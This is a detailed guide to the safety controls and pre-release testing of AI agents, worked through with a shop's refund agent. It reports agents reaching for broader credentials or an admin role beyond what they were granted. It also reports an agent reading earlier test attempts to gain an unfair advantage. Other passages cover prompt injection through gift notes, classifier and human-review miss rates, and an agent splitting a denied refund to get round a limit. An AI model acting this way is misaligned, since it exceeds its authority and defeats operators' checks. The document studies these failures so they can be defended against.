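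Free frameworks come with fewer promises than paid services. LangChain publishes the JavaScript version of LangGraph under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The authors provide the code "as is", give no warranty of any kind and accept no liability for damage. These terms apply to every use, from a student's experiment to a bank's payment agent. Such disclaimers are normal in open-source software, and many people would be unwilling to give their code away without them. Code released on these terms can still be maintained, and LangChain runs a bounty programme for people who report security flaws in its open-source projects. But a shop that loses money because of a bug in the framework shouldn't expect to recover anything under the licence, although legislation may limit what a disclaimer can exclude.

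### The 2025 AI Agent Index

A developer who can't inspect a product's safeguards has to rely on what the vendor discloses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines how much companies disclose about 30 prominent agents. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total, as of 31 December 2025. Seven of them filled in the entries, and at least one other person reviewed each entry.

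The Index uses only public information, such as documentation, demonstrations and published papers. The researchers sometimes opened accounts to look at an agent's interface, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, general-purpose and able to make at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a large or prominent company. Twelve of the agents are chat applications, five operate web browsers and 13 are enterprise agents, which automate work inside businesses. The enterprise agents are the closest to the refund agent, and they include visual builders such as Copilot Studio, Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit.

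Companies published little about safety. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, covering subjects such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Enterprise agents had the largest share missing, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The order of the first two is uncertain, because browser agents were slightly worse than enterprise agents in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of 20 February 2026 based on earlier counts. Chat agents had the smallest share missing in both versions.

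Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the project's own summary, identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

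Companies often publish safety tests of the underlying language model instead. Staufer, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that much of an agent's behaviour comes from its tools, memory and planning, which tests of the model alone don't cover. He is right that model tests are a poor substitute. Even if a model provider has thoroughly tested whether its model helps people build weapons, the shop still knows almost nothing about whether its agent will act on what a gift note says.

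The Index also found that agents sold to consumers typically came with built-in safeguards, such as limits on what their tools could do, while platforms for building agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and AgentKit, generally offered optional guardrails, with little documentation of built-in protection. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or other containment. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents.

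Delegating safeguards this way matters more because people on enterprise platforms are mostly involved while they design the agent. Once deployed, an agent may start work whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved while it runs. The researchers documented this pattern on six platforms, including Copilot Studio and AgentKit. For many enterprise agents, they couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Some platforms offer no way to stop a single agent, so a customer has to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment.

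HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, lets businesses create agents by filling in templates in its Breeze product. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, which is stricter than most of the frameworks, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. If the refund agent ran this way, the default could stop protecting the shop as soon as the shop put the agent into regular use.

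Breeze has other protections. Its agents mostly act on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside. HubSpot puts a protective layer around the model and holds standard security certifications. It also reports penetration testing by PacketLabs, but publishes neither the methods nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product in which neither party can fully see the other's part. HubSpot can't foresee every use a customer will make of Breeze, and the customer can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent.

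The Index measures disclosure, so a blank entry doesn't show that a safeguard is missing. The 25 of 30 agents with no published internal safety results may still have been tested, and HubSpot may have excellent results that it keeps private. A blank still matters to the shop, which can't choose the safer of two platforms if neither publishes its tests.

The Index also provides little direct evidence about frameworks. It includes only agents that people could use with minimal setup and no software engineering, which excludes frameworks such as LangChain. It also excludes agents built for a single field, and its selection criteria favour well-known companies. The researchers read documentation in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed disclosures in other languages. The results are also becoming dated. For example, the Index includes AgentKit, but OpenAI has since decided to withdraw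 its Agent Builder. Framework vendors' own documentation shows similar delegation to developers, but the Index's percentages can't be generalised to frameworks.

### The argument over permissive defaults

Microsoft gives the clearest reason for leaving settings to developers. Its framework has no limits on text length or request rates because "it doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario". Microsoft makes this argument only about limits, but it extends naturally to approvals. A framework's maintainers never see most of the agents built with it, so they can't tell whether a developer's function called *process* looks up the weather or empties a bank account.

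Strict defaults also have drawbacks. If every tool needed approval, the kettle complaint would require three approvals, for the order lookup, the refund and the email. A shop with 200 such complaints a day would have to make 600 decisions, which would take five hours at 30 seconds each. Whoever did it would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Strict defaults can also make a working agent look broken. In Claude Managed Agents, a session that needs approval waits indefinitely for an answer. A developer who hadn't planned for this might think the agent had crashed and turn off approval for every tool, including the dangerous ones.

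Vendors already recognise many dangerous tools in advance, such as one that issues refunds, without knowing anything about the business that will use them. Microsoft tells developers to consider whether a tool has side effects, handles sensitive data, does something irreversible or affects many things at once. Vercel recommends approval rules for tools that spend money, send messages, execute code, change data or access private information. OpenAI's example of an approval rule pauses an email if the subject line contains the word "refund".

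Some vendors' products distinguish actions that can run freely from those that need approval. Agenta's "Allow reads" policy lets tools that only read information run without approval and requires it for tools that change something, but new agents start on "Allow all". Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that request the user's approval before high-risk steps such as payments. The makers of these agents can tell that payments are worth checking without knowing what users will buy.

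Under a rule like "Allow reads", the refund agent would look up orders freely but wait for approval before issuing a refund or sending an email. This would cut the shop's 600 daily decisions to 400. If only refunds needed approval, there would be 200, or an hour and forty minutes of work. The shop might then decide to let refunds under €50 go through automatically. A vendor can't choose that figure because it depends on the shop's prices, profits and patience. Microsoft's argument is therefore a good reason to leave thresholds to the developer, but a much weaker reason to let every refund through until the developer sets one.

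Vendors also have to set defaults without knowing what will be reasonable for each use. OpenAI chose a limit of ten turns and LangChain chose 9,999 steps, and neither knew what the shop's agent would do. It helps to compare the harm from a default that is too strict, usually delay and annoyance, with the harm from one that is too loose, which for a payment tool is lost money. A strict default isn't always safer, because delay can be the more serious harm in some uses, such as an agent that raises a medical alarm.

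The reply is weaker where the vendor can't see what a tool does. If Agenta offers a connection to a payment service, it can label each action as a read or a write. But if the shop writes its own refund function, the framework receives a name, a description and some code, and would have to infer the label or require the shop to supply it. Labels can also mislead, because dividing tools into reads and writes misses the risk of exposing private data. An agent that looks up another customer's address and includes it in its reply has leaked private information using only a read-only tool. Microsoft and Vercel both list access to private data as a reason to require approval.

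How much permissive defaults matter depends on how many developers keep them. If almost everyone who builds a payment agent adds an approval step anyway, the defaults do little harm. Vendors don't say in their guides to these settings how often developers change them. Newcomers are probably the most likely to keep the defaults.

On balance, permissive defaults are defensible for a developer's own functions, because the developer knows what they do and the vendor doesn't. They are hard to defend for ready-made connections to payment and email services, because the vendor knows that these tools spend money or send messages and could require approval until the customer decides otherwise. For the developer's own functions, a framework could replace the default with a requirement that the developer mark each tool as needing approval or not before the framework will start, which would mean answering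 three questions for the refund agent.

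## How can an action be stopped or approved before it happens?

A shop that doesn't want to rely on the default settings can step in at four points between the model's request for a refund and the payment. It can limit what the model is able to request, run a classifier over the text that enters and leaves the agent, hold the request until a person approves it, and check it against written rules outside the agent's code. Suppose the shop has opened an American site that pays 2,000 refunds a day in dollars. (All its figures are illustrative.)

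### Narrow tools and credentials

The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and the model writes both. The checks Microsoft recommends would compare the amount with the order before paying, and so would stop a $400 refund for a $40 kettle. The shop could also remove the amount from the tool. The model would then name the damaged item and the shop's code would look up the price, so a sentence in a gift note could not make the model enter a different amount.

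This would also rule out partial refunds, such as $10 for a dented lid, and it would weaken the later controls, because approval gates and policy engines work from the arguments in a tool call and can't check an amount that isn't there. The shop therefore keeps the amount but removes whatever the model has no reason to choose, especially the customer's identity, which should come from the shop's login system. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an AWS post, similarly distinguishes the arguments in a tool call, which the model writes, from the customer details in a login token, which it can't alter.

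Credentials for reading data need the same care. If the order lookup uses a password that gives access to the whole customer database, the agent can fetch anyone's address. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a stricter arrangement in which a program in front of the tools swaps the user's login token for one with narrower rights. The database then returns only the rows and columns that this user may see. A manipulated agent could still request another customer's order, but the database would return nothing.

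Narrow credentials only help if the agent can't find broader ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a coding agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another incident, in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both agents were trying to finish their tasks, and neither account mentions an attacker.

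The shop has to do most of this work itself, and it depends on the payment company to offer keys with limits. Even with such keys, the shop can't take away authority that the job requires, so an agent that can refund a cracked kettle can also refund one that arrived intact.

### Guardrails that classify text

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores text for risk. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails returns scores between 0 and 1 for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information such as passwords. The developer chooses which text to check and the score at which to block it. For the refund agent, the result of the order lookup is an obvious text to check, because it includes the gift note that the model will read.

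AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that a low threshold blocks legitimate requests and a high one may let threats through. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, found that the default threshold for violent content, 0.2, blocked the message "i will kill you", as intended. However, a customer whose kettle arrived broken will occasionally send the shop a similar message, and may still deserve a refund.

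Jinno also sent a different threat, written in Japanese, four times, and the filter blocked it three times. He thinks the score was fluctuating around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the filter can treat identical text differently. Code that compares a refund with $100 would give the same result every time.

Anthropic has published error rates for a classifier that checks actions instead of messages. In Claude Code, its coding agent, "auto mode" replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. The classifier first runs a quick check on each action that Claude Code's standing rules haven't already allowed, then re-examines any flagged action with a slower check that reasons before answering. Anthropic tested both checks on tool calls by its employees, dangerous actions its agents had attempted, and synthetic attempts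 to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. If the same rates held for refunds, the quick check alone would block 170 of 2,000 honest requests a day, and both checks together would block eight. Of ten dishonest requests, the quick check alone would probably miss at most one, and both together about two.

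The 17% figure is the most important and the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" some code but didn't mention the destructive command that Claude then chose.

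The design also has a drawback for a shop. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier and keeps text planted in a document from reaching it. But a refund classifier built this way wouldn't receive the result of the order lookup either, so it couldn't confirm that the kettle cost $40.

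Newer figures look better but need careful reading. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had not been given. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, the equivalent feature in Codex.

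That result shows little about Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks on their own. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The OpenAI figures show more about what an automatic reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, so Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may do better.

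A vendor can supply the classifier, but the developer has to fit it to the agent. AWS recommends running a guardrail for days or weeks without blocking anything, then labelling a sample of the scored messages by hand before choosing a threshold. Jinno found that the checks on an agent's output require a complete reply, so when an agent sent its reply a few words at a time, as many chat windows do, the guardrail blocked everything.

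### LangChain's approval middleware

With an approval gate, a person makes the decision. LangChain's version is a piece of middleware that the developer adds to the agent, together with a policy for each tool. In simplified form, the shop's policy could be:

```
approval_policy = {
    issue_refund:   pause if amount > 100
                    manager may approve, edit or reject
    look_up_order:  run without asking
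    send_email:     run without asking
}
```

A customer now writes that her $180 coffee machine arrived broken. LangChain describes a cycle that would go as follows.

1. The model returns a tool call for a refund of $180.
2. The middleware looks up *issue_refund* in the policy and compares the amount with the limit. A $40 refund would run immediately, but this one needs a decision.
3. The middleware raises an interrupt, which pauses the run, and LangGraph saves the agent's state. The developer has to provide a checkpointer for this.
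4. The shop's application shows the request to a manager and collects her answer. LangChain supplies the pause, but the shop has to make sure that somebody is there to respond.
5. If the manager approves, the refund will run as requested. If she edits it, it will run with her changes. If she rejects it, the tool won't run and the model will receive her reason.
6. The application sends her decision back, the program loads the saved state, and the agent carries on.

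LangChain offers a fourth answer, "respond", for tools that ask a person a question. The reviewer's text becomes the tool's result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model treats the text as the output of a successful call. If a manager used it to write "not this time", the agent could tell the customer that her money was on its way.

With LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool runs without approval unless the developer lists it in the policy. If the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit next month and forgets to update the policy, the agent will be able to issue any amount of credit while the staff believe that approval is switched on. The approval handler from Strands Agents instead sends a tool call to a person unless the tool is on an allowed or trusted list. A forgotten entry then leads to an unnecessary review, which is a much better way for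 the shop to discover the mistake.

Some of the middleware's details could lead to a wrong payment:

- The condition in the policy runs again when the agent resumes. Suppose it converts Canadian refunds at the current exchange rate, and a request worth $101 on Monday is worth $99 when the manager rejects it on Tuesday. The condition no longer calls for a review, so the middleware ignores her answer and the refund goes through.
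- When several requests are waiting, LangChain's default mode matches answers to requests by their order. If the manager's screen sorts them by amount, her approval of a $110 refund could end up attached to one for $900. A newer mode gives each request its own identifier, and LangChain recommends it for new agents.
- In the newer mode, one invalid answer in a group can leave the other requests marked as pending after their tools have already run. Answering them again pays those customers twice, unless the payment company recognises the repeat.
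- A manager who cuts a refund from $180 to $20 may prompt the model to think again and request another. LangChain advises reviewers to keep their edits small.

The reviewer also needs enough information to disagree, and she can hardly judge whether a refund is right from an order number and an amount alone. LangChain's JavaScript reference page, *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, shows how a developer can write a function that builds the description she sees from the tool call and the agent's state. The shop could use it to show the price, the customer's message and any earlier refunds. The manager never sees refunds below the limit. For the others, a photograph could also help her notice that the broken coffee machine is a different model from the one on the order, which is hard to write down as a rule.

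### How many refunds can a person review?

If 12% of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds exceed $100, the manager has 240 to review. At two minutes each, that takes eight hours, a full working day, and the other 1,760 refunds still go through without review. The shop could ask her to spend 30 seconds on each and finish in two hours, but she would save the time mainly by not checking the photographs.

People also get worse at this as they go on. Anthropic reports an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the research company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran.)

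The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, regardless of session length. The testers caught only six that the classifier had missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the classifier the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than engineers who were. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start, in which case part of the decline wouldn't be due to fatigue.

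Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Many of them probably never got into the habit of reading the prompts, and giving reviewers more breaks wouldn't fix that.

The shop's manager would reach her fiftieth review after an hour and forty minutes. Her attention might hold up better than the testers' did, since she makes one kind of decision and can learn what a bad refund looks like. The shop could test this by occasionally adding a plainly wrong refund to her queue and recording whether she stops it.

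Asking her for approval less often would also help. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so comparing the two figures isn't a fair test of attention, but they suggest that people engage with a decision when it seems worth making. Anthropic says its classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, but the experiment casts doubt on how often such review happens.

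### AgentCore Policy

A policy engine checks every tool call it receives against written rules. AWS made its version generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules apply at the AgentCore Gateway, a service that passes tool calls from agents to tools. Because the rules are outside the agent's code, a security team can change them without changing the agent, and a prompt injection that alters the model's behavior has no effect on them.

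AWS's customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Each rule permits or forbids a request according to its principal (the identity behind it), its action (the tool) and its resource (the gateway). A rule can also set conditions on the tool's arguments or on facts in the login token. This one permits refunds of up to $100:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
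  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

Here is what happens when the agent wants to refund the $40 kettle.

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools are available. The gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny, so the model never learns that they exist.
2. The model requests the refund, and the agent's program sends the call to the gateway.
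3. The policy engine compares the call with every rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out the order of priority: a matching "forbid" always leads to a denial, otherwise a matching "permit" allows the call, and if no rule matches, the engine denies it.
4. The rule above matches, so the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. It would refuse a call for $180, because no rule permits one.

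If the shop forgets to write a rule for its new store-credit tool, the agent can't use it, because the system denies whatever the rules don't mention. LangChain's middleware does the opposite and allows unlisted tools.

The shop has to make the two controls consistent. Even if the manager approves the $180 refund in LangChain's middleware, the gateway will still refuse it unless the shop adds another rule, such as one that permits refunds of up to $500 when the request carries the manager's identity. AWS's documentation has a similar example, in which only a user called John may issue refunds of "$500 or less". The rule printed beneath it is *amount < 500*. The slip is harmless, but a policy engine enforces the rule as written, so John can't refund exactly $500.

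A broad permission can cancel the limit in a narrow one. The agent also has to look up orders and send emails, so a developer might add a rule that permits everything. The $100 limit would then have no effect, because a single matching permit is enough. Jinno's test used such a rule because the engine would otherwise have denied every ordinary request. A shop that copies this set-up should write its limit as a rule that forbids refunds above $100, since a forbid rule takes priority over any permit.

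AWS provides automated checks for some mistakes of this kind. They use mathematical logic to find rules that can never apply, that always apply, or that contradict each other. Customers can also describe a rule in plain English, have a language model translate it into Cedar, and run the same checks on the result. These tools cannot detect a wrong amount, such as $1,000 where the shop meant $100.

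Since June 2026, policies have also been able to use scores from the guardrail classifiers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the classifiers can check the inputs of each tool call and the outputs of each permitted action. For instance, the shop could withhold the result of an order lookup if it scores high for prompt injection. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises "deterministic enforcement", meaning that the same request always gets the same decision. That is true of the $100 rule, but in a guardrail rule only the comparison with the threshold is exact, and the score can still be wrong.

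Before enforcing a rule, the shop can set it to "log only" and count how many real requests it would have blocked. The whole engine also has a log-only setting, which overrides the settings of individual rules. If the shop leaves the engine-wide setting on after testing, refunds that its rules should have stopped will be logged but still go through.

The engine can also shut off a tool in an emergency. AWS gives an example of a short rule that forbids all use of a refund tool and leaves the other tools working. Rule changes take effect within a few seconds, and the engine evaluates each call separately, so the rule would also stop refunds in conversations already under way. A changed permission in Claude Managed Agents would not stop them in existing conversations.

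### What a refund rule can't check

The rule applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. In the prototype, the refund function is part of the agent's own program and uses the shop's payment key directly, so the policy engine would never receive the request. The shop has to put the refund tool behind the gateway and then remove the key from everywhere else the agent can reach. Until it does, the agent can issue refunds that bypass the rule, even though the rule may look fine on AWS's console.

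The rule also doesn't distinguish a justified refund of $90 from an unjustified one. Suppose two customers each ask for $90 back, one for a blender that arrived broken and the other for a blender that works. Both requests use the same tool and amount, so the rule permits both. Adding an argument such as *damage_confirmed* wouldn't help much, because the model would fill it in. The confirmation would have to come from a source that the model can't write to, such as the warehouse's record of returned goods.

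Cedar also evaluates each request separately. According to InfoQ (2026), this makes its decisions easy to audit, but it means Cedar can't describe a sequence of actions. Fifty refunds of $90, totaling $4,500, would all pass. An agent whose request for a $180 refund was denied might even split it into two $90 refunds while trying to be helpful.

AWS has addressed part of this with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes rules that cap the total an agent may transfer and rules that allow transfers only to accounts the agent has already looked up. The shop could adapt these to cap total refunds in a conversation at $200, or to require a manager's approval within the previous hour. The approval would have to come through a tool that only managers can use, or the agent could approve its own request.

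These rules only count events within one session, and the program that calls the gateway decides when a new session begins. AWS therefore warns that such a limit isn't a security control against a determined caller. If the shop starts a new session for every chat, the count returns to zero when a customer comes back in the afternoon. A cap on the day's total belongs on the payment key, where every refund counts towards it. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating a rule also ends the sessions in progress, so customers in the middle of a complaint may have to start again.

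### Sandboxes

Rules for individual tools work well when each tool does one thing, but a tool that runs code or shell commands can do almost anything in a single call, and its effects are hard to predict from the arguments. In *How are you handling auditability and policy enforcement in multi-step agents?*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, pawel-twardziak points out that the file permissions in one of the company's products don't cover shell commands or tools that developers write themselves. He recommends a sandbox for those cases.

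When the refund agent runs code to add up the prices of 60 damaged kettles, the code needs only the spreadsheet. The shop can run it in a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials. If a malicious spreadsheet then leads the agent to write a harmful script, the script can't send the customer list anywhere. But the sandbox won't stop a bad refund that the agent requests through the proper tool.

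A platform may supply the sandbox, but the developer decides what it can reach and has to keep revising that decision. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. If the shop later wants its agent to run code that checks a courier's tracking page, it will have to allow a connection to that one site. Allowing all internet traffic would be quicker and the agent would work just as well in normal use, but the sandbox would no longer limit which sites the code could contact if something went wrong.

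## How are agents tested before release?

Limits and approval gates reduce the damage a bad refund can do, but the shop also needs to know how often its agent gets refunds right. Developers measure this with an offline evaluation, which scores the agent on a prepared set of test cases before release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a test's transcript (the trace of everything the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the system afterwards). The agent may tell a customer that her $40 is on its way, but the outcome is whether the payment account shows a refund.

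### A test set for the refund agent

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures. Changes made early in an agent's development tend to have large effects, so a small set of cases is enough to detect them. The shop can take its cases from old complaints, and two people who know the refund policy should decide each one separately. If one would refund a scratched kettle and the other wouldn't, the policy is unclear, and the shop has to clarify it before it can fairly mark the agent wrong.

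Some cases should end without a refund. While testing web search in Claude, Anthropic learned that if a team checks only whether an agent acts when it should, it may end up with an agent that acts almost every time. A shop that tested only cracked kettles would give full marks to an agent that refunds everybody. Its set might include these cases (the shop's figures are again illustrative):

| Complaint | Correct result |
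|---|---|
| A $40 kettle arrived cracked | One refund of $40 |
| A pan has a dented lid, and the customer wants to keep it | One refund of $10 |
| A blender works, but the customer has gone off the colour | No refund, and an explanation of the policy |
| A toaster burned the customer's hand | No refund yet, and a handover to a person |
| The customer wants a refund on a neighbour's order | No refund, and no details of the order |

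Each case needs a starting state, a customer and a list of checks. In simplified form:

```
case: cracked kettle
  start:     order 4417, kettle, $40, delivered 6 days ago
  customer:  impatient, writes one line at a time, wants her money back
  outcome:   exactly one refund, for order 4417, of $40
             no other order changed
  path:      customer's identity checked before the refund
  reply:     states the amount and when it will arrive
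  runs:      8, each from a fresh copy
```

A second language model usually plays the customer. Lyft's simulated riders were much too polite, so the shop should base its simulated customers on real messages.

The shop should test the agent it plans to release, with the same model, instructions, tools, middleware and policy rules. The agent should work on a copy of the order system and a payment account that moves no real money. Every run has to start from a fresh copy. If the first run's refund is still on record in the second, the agent will correctly refuse to pay again and be marked wrong. Leftover data can also raise a score. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts.

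The shop should also vary the test conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two public benchmarks, one of which simulates an airline's customer service. They reworded each task in five ways and, in separate runs, injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the faults well, but rewording caused some of them much more trouble. The shop could reword the kettle complaint with little effort. It could also make the payment service time out just after paying, to see whether the agent pays twice.

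The shop should choose its release threshold before it sees the results. It might require the right outcome in at least 90% of cases and no overpayment in any run. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide catastrophic behavior that occurs only 1% of the time. They suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to production.

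The shop then reruns the whole set whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a tool or a policy rule, and whenever the payment company changes the wording of its refund tool. A sudden failure in a case that the agent has long passed suggests that something has broken.

### Code, models and people as graders

Code can check most of what matters about a refund by counting the refunds in the payment account, comparing the amounts and confirming that nothing else has changed. Code checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

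Anthropic also advises against checking that an agent followed an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't anticipate. But its example refund test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The advice and the test are consistent if the shop checks only the steps it would insist on from a human clerk. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine and the outcome is right, but someone who guessed a reference could also avoid the check.

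People sometimes disagree about what counts as a pass. In a later version of the airline benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic thinks the model found a better solution for the user. An airline that had to honour the loophole might still call it a failure.

A language model used as a judge can grade what code can't, such as whether a reply clearly explains a refusal. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Human experts are the most trustworthy graders, but they are slow and expensive, so teams mostly use them to check the judge's grades and read a sample of transcripts.

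### Calibrating the judge

A judge is a language model with instructions, and the shop has to test it before relying on its grades. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a broad question, reading transcripts to find the difficult cases, and turning the question into written conditions. People then label transcripts that were not used to write the conditions, and the team compares their labels with the judge's.

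Suppose the shop's experts label 200 replies, and the judge grades the same ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass (180 replies) | 176 | 4 |
| Experts fail (20 replies) | 10 | 10 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 186 of the 200 replies, or 93%, but it passes half of the bad ones. A judge that passed every reply would still agree with the experts on 90%. Cohen's kappa makes this weakness easier to see by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Given how often each side passes a reply, chance alone would produce 84.4% agreement, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

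Even the miss rate is a rough estimate, because with only 20 bad replies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. So the shop should add more bad replies to the batch. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample of passes and failures for this kind of check.

Anthropic's Claude Code classifier shows the same problem on a real system. With both checks running, it missed 17% of the dangerous actions but correctly classified about 99.5% of all the real actions in the test.

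The shop can look for bias in the judge by changing something that shouldn't affect the grade. For example, it could present the same refusal once in a curt reply and once in a long, warm one, or swap the order of two replies the judge is comparing. If the agent and the judge use the same model, a second judge that uses another company's model would help show whether the first grades its own style too generously.

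The model that checks an agent may be unreliable too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the whole task. This argument is persuasive when the transcript contains the evidence. Sometimes it doesn't. For example, a judge that reads only the conversation can't know that the blender a customer reports as broken actually works.

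How strict the judge should be depends on its purpose. When looking for rare harm, Kirgis and colleagues would minimise missed cases and accept more false alarms, because a person can check the few transcripts the judge flags. If it flags 30 of the shop's 400 test runs, someone can read all 30 in an afternoon.

### What 50 cases can show

Suppose the agent passes 45 of 50 cases, with one run each. Its score is 90%, but another 50 complaints would probably have produced a slightly different score. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here *p* is the share passed, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence:

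```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) )  /  ( 1 + z²/n )

p = 0.9, n = 50:   (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077   =   79% to 96%
```

At 2,000 refunds a day, that range means between about 90 and 430 mistakes daily. If the agent had passed 450 of 500 cases, the score would still be 90%, but the interval would narrow to 87–92%.

Small test sets also make a release threshold easier to pass by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 85% will pass at least 45 of 50 cases about 22% of the time. A team that keeps rewording the instructions and rerunning the tests has several chances to pass by luck, so it should hold back some cases for the final decision.

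The interval is valid only if the cases are a random sample of real complaints. Cases taken from past failures are probably harder than average. They are good for comparing two versions of the agent but poor for forecasting how it will do with customers.

Running each case only once also doesn't show how much the agent's results vary. If the agent has a 90% chance of handling the cracked kettle correctly, and each run is independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all *k* runs pass^k. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding in at least one of *k* runs, which suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts. The shop should use pass^k because each customer's refund has to be right the first time.

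The independence assumption matters because an agent that always handles the same nine cases in ten correctly, and always fails on the tenth, would also average 90% but would pass all eight runs on 90% of the cases. This agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the kind of complaint it gets wrong and send those complaints to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with an outcome-consistency score. For each task they compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

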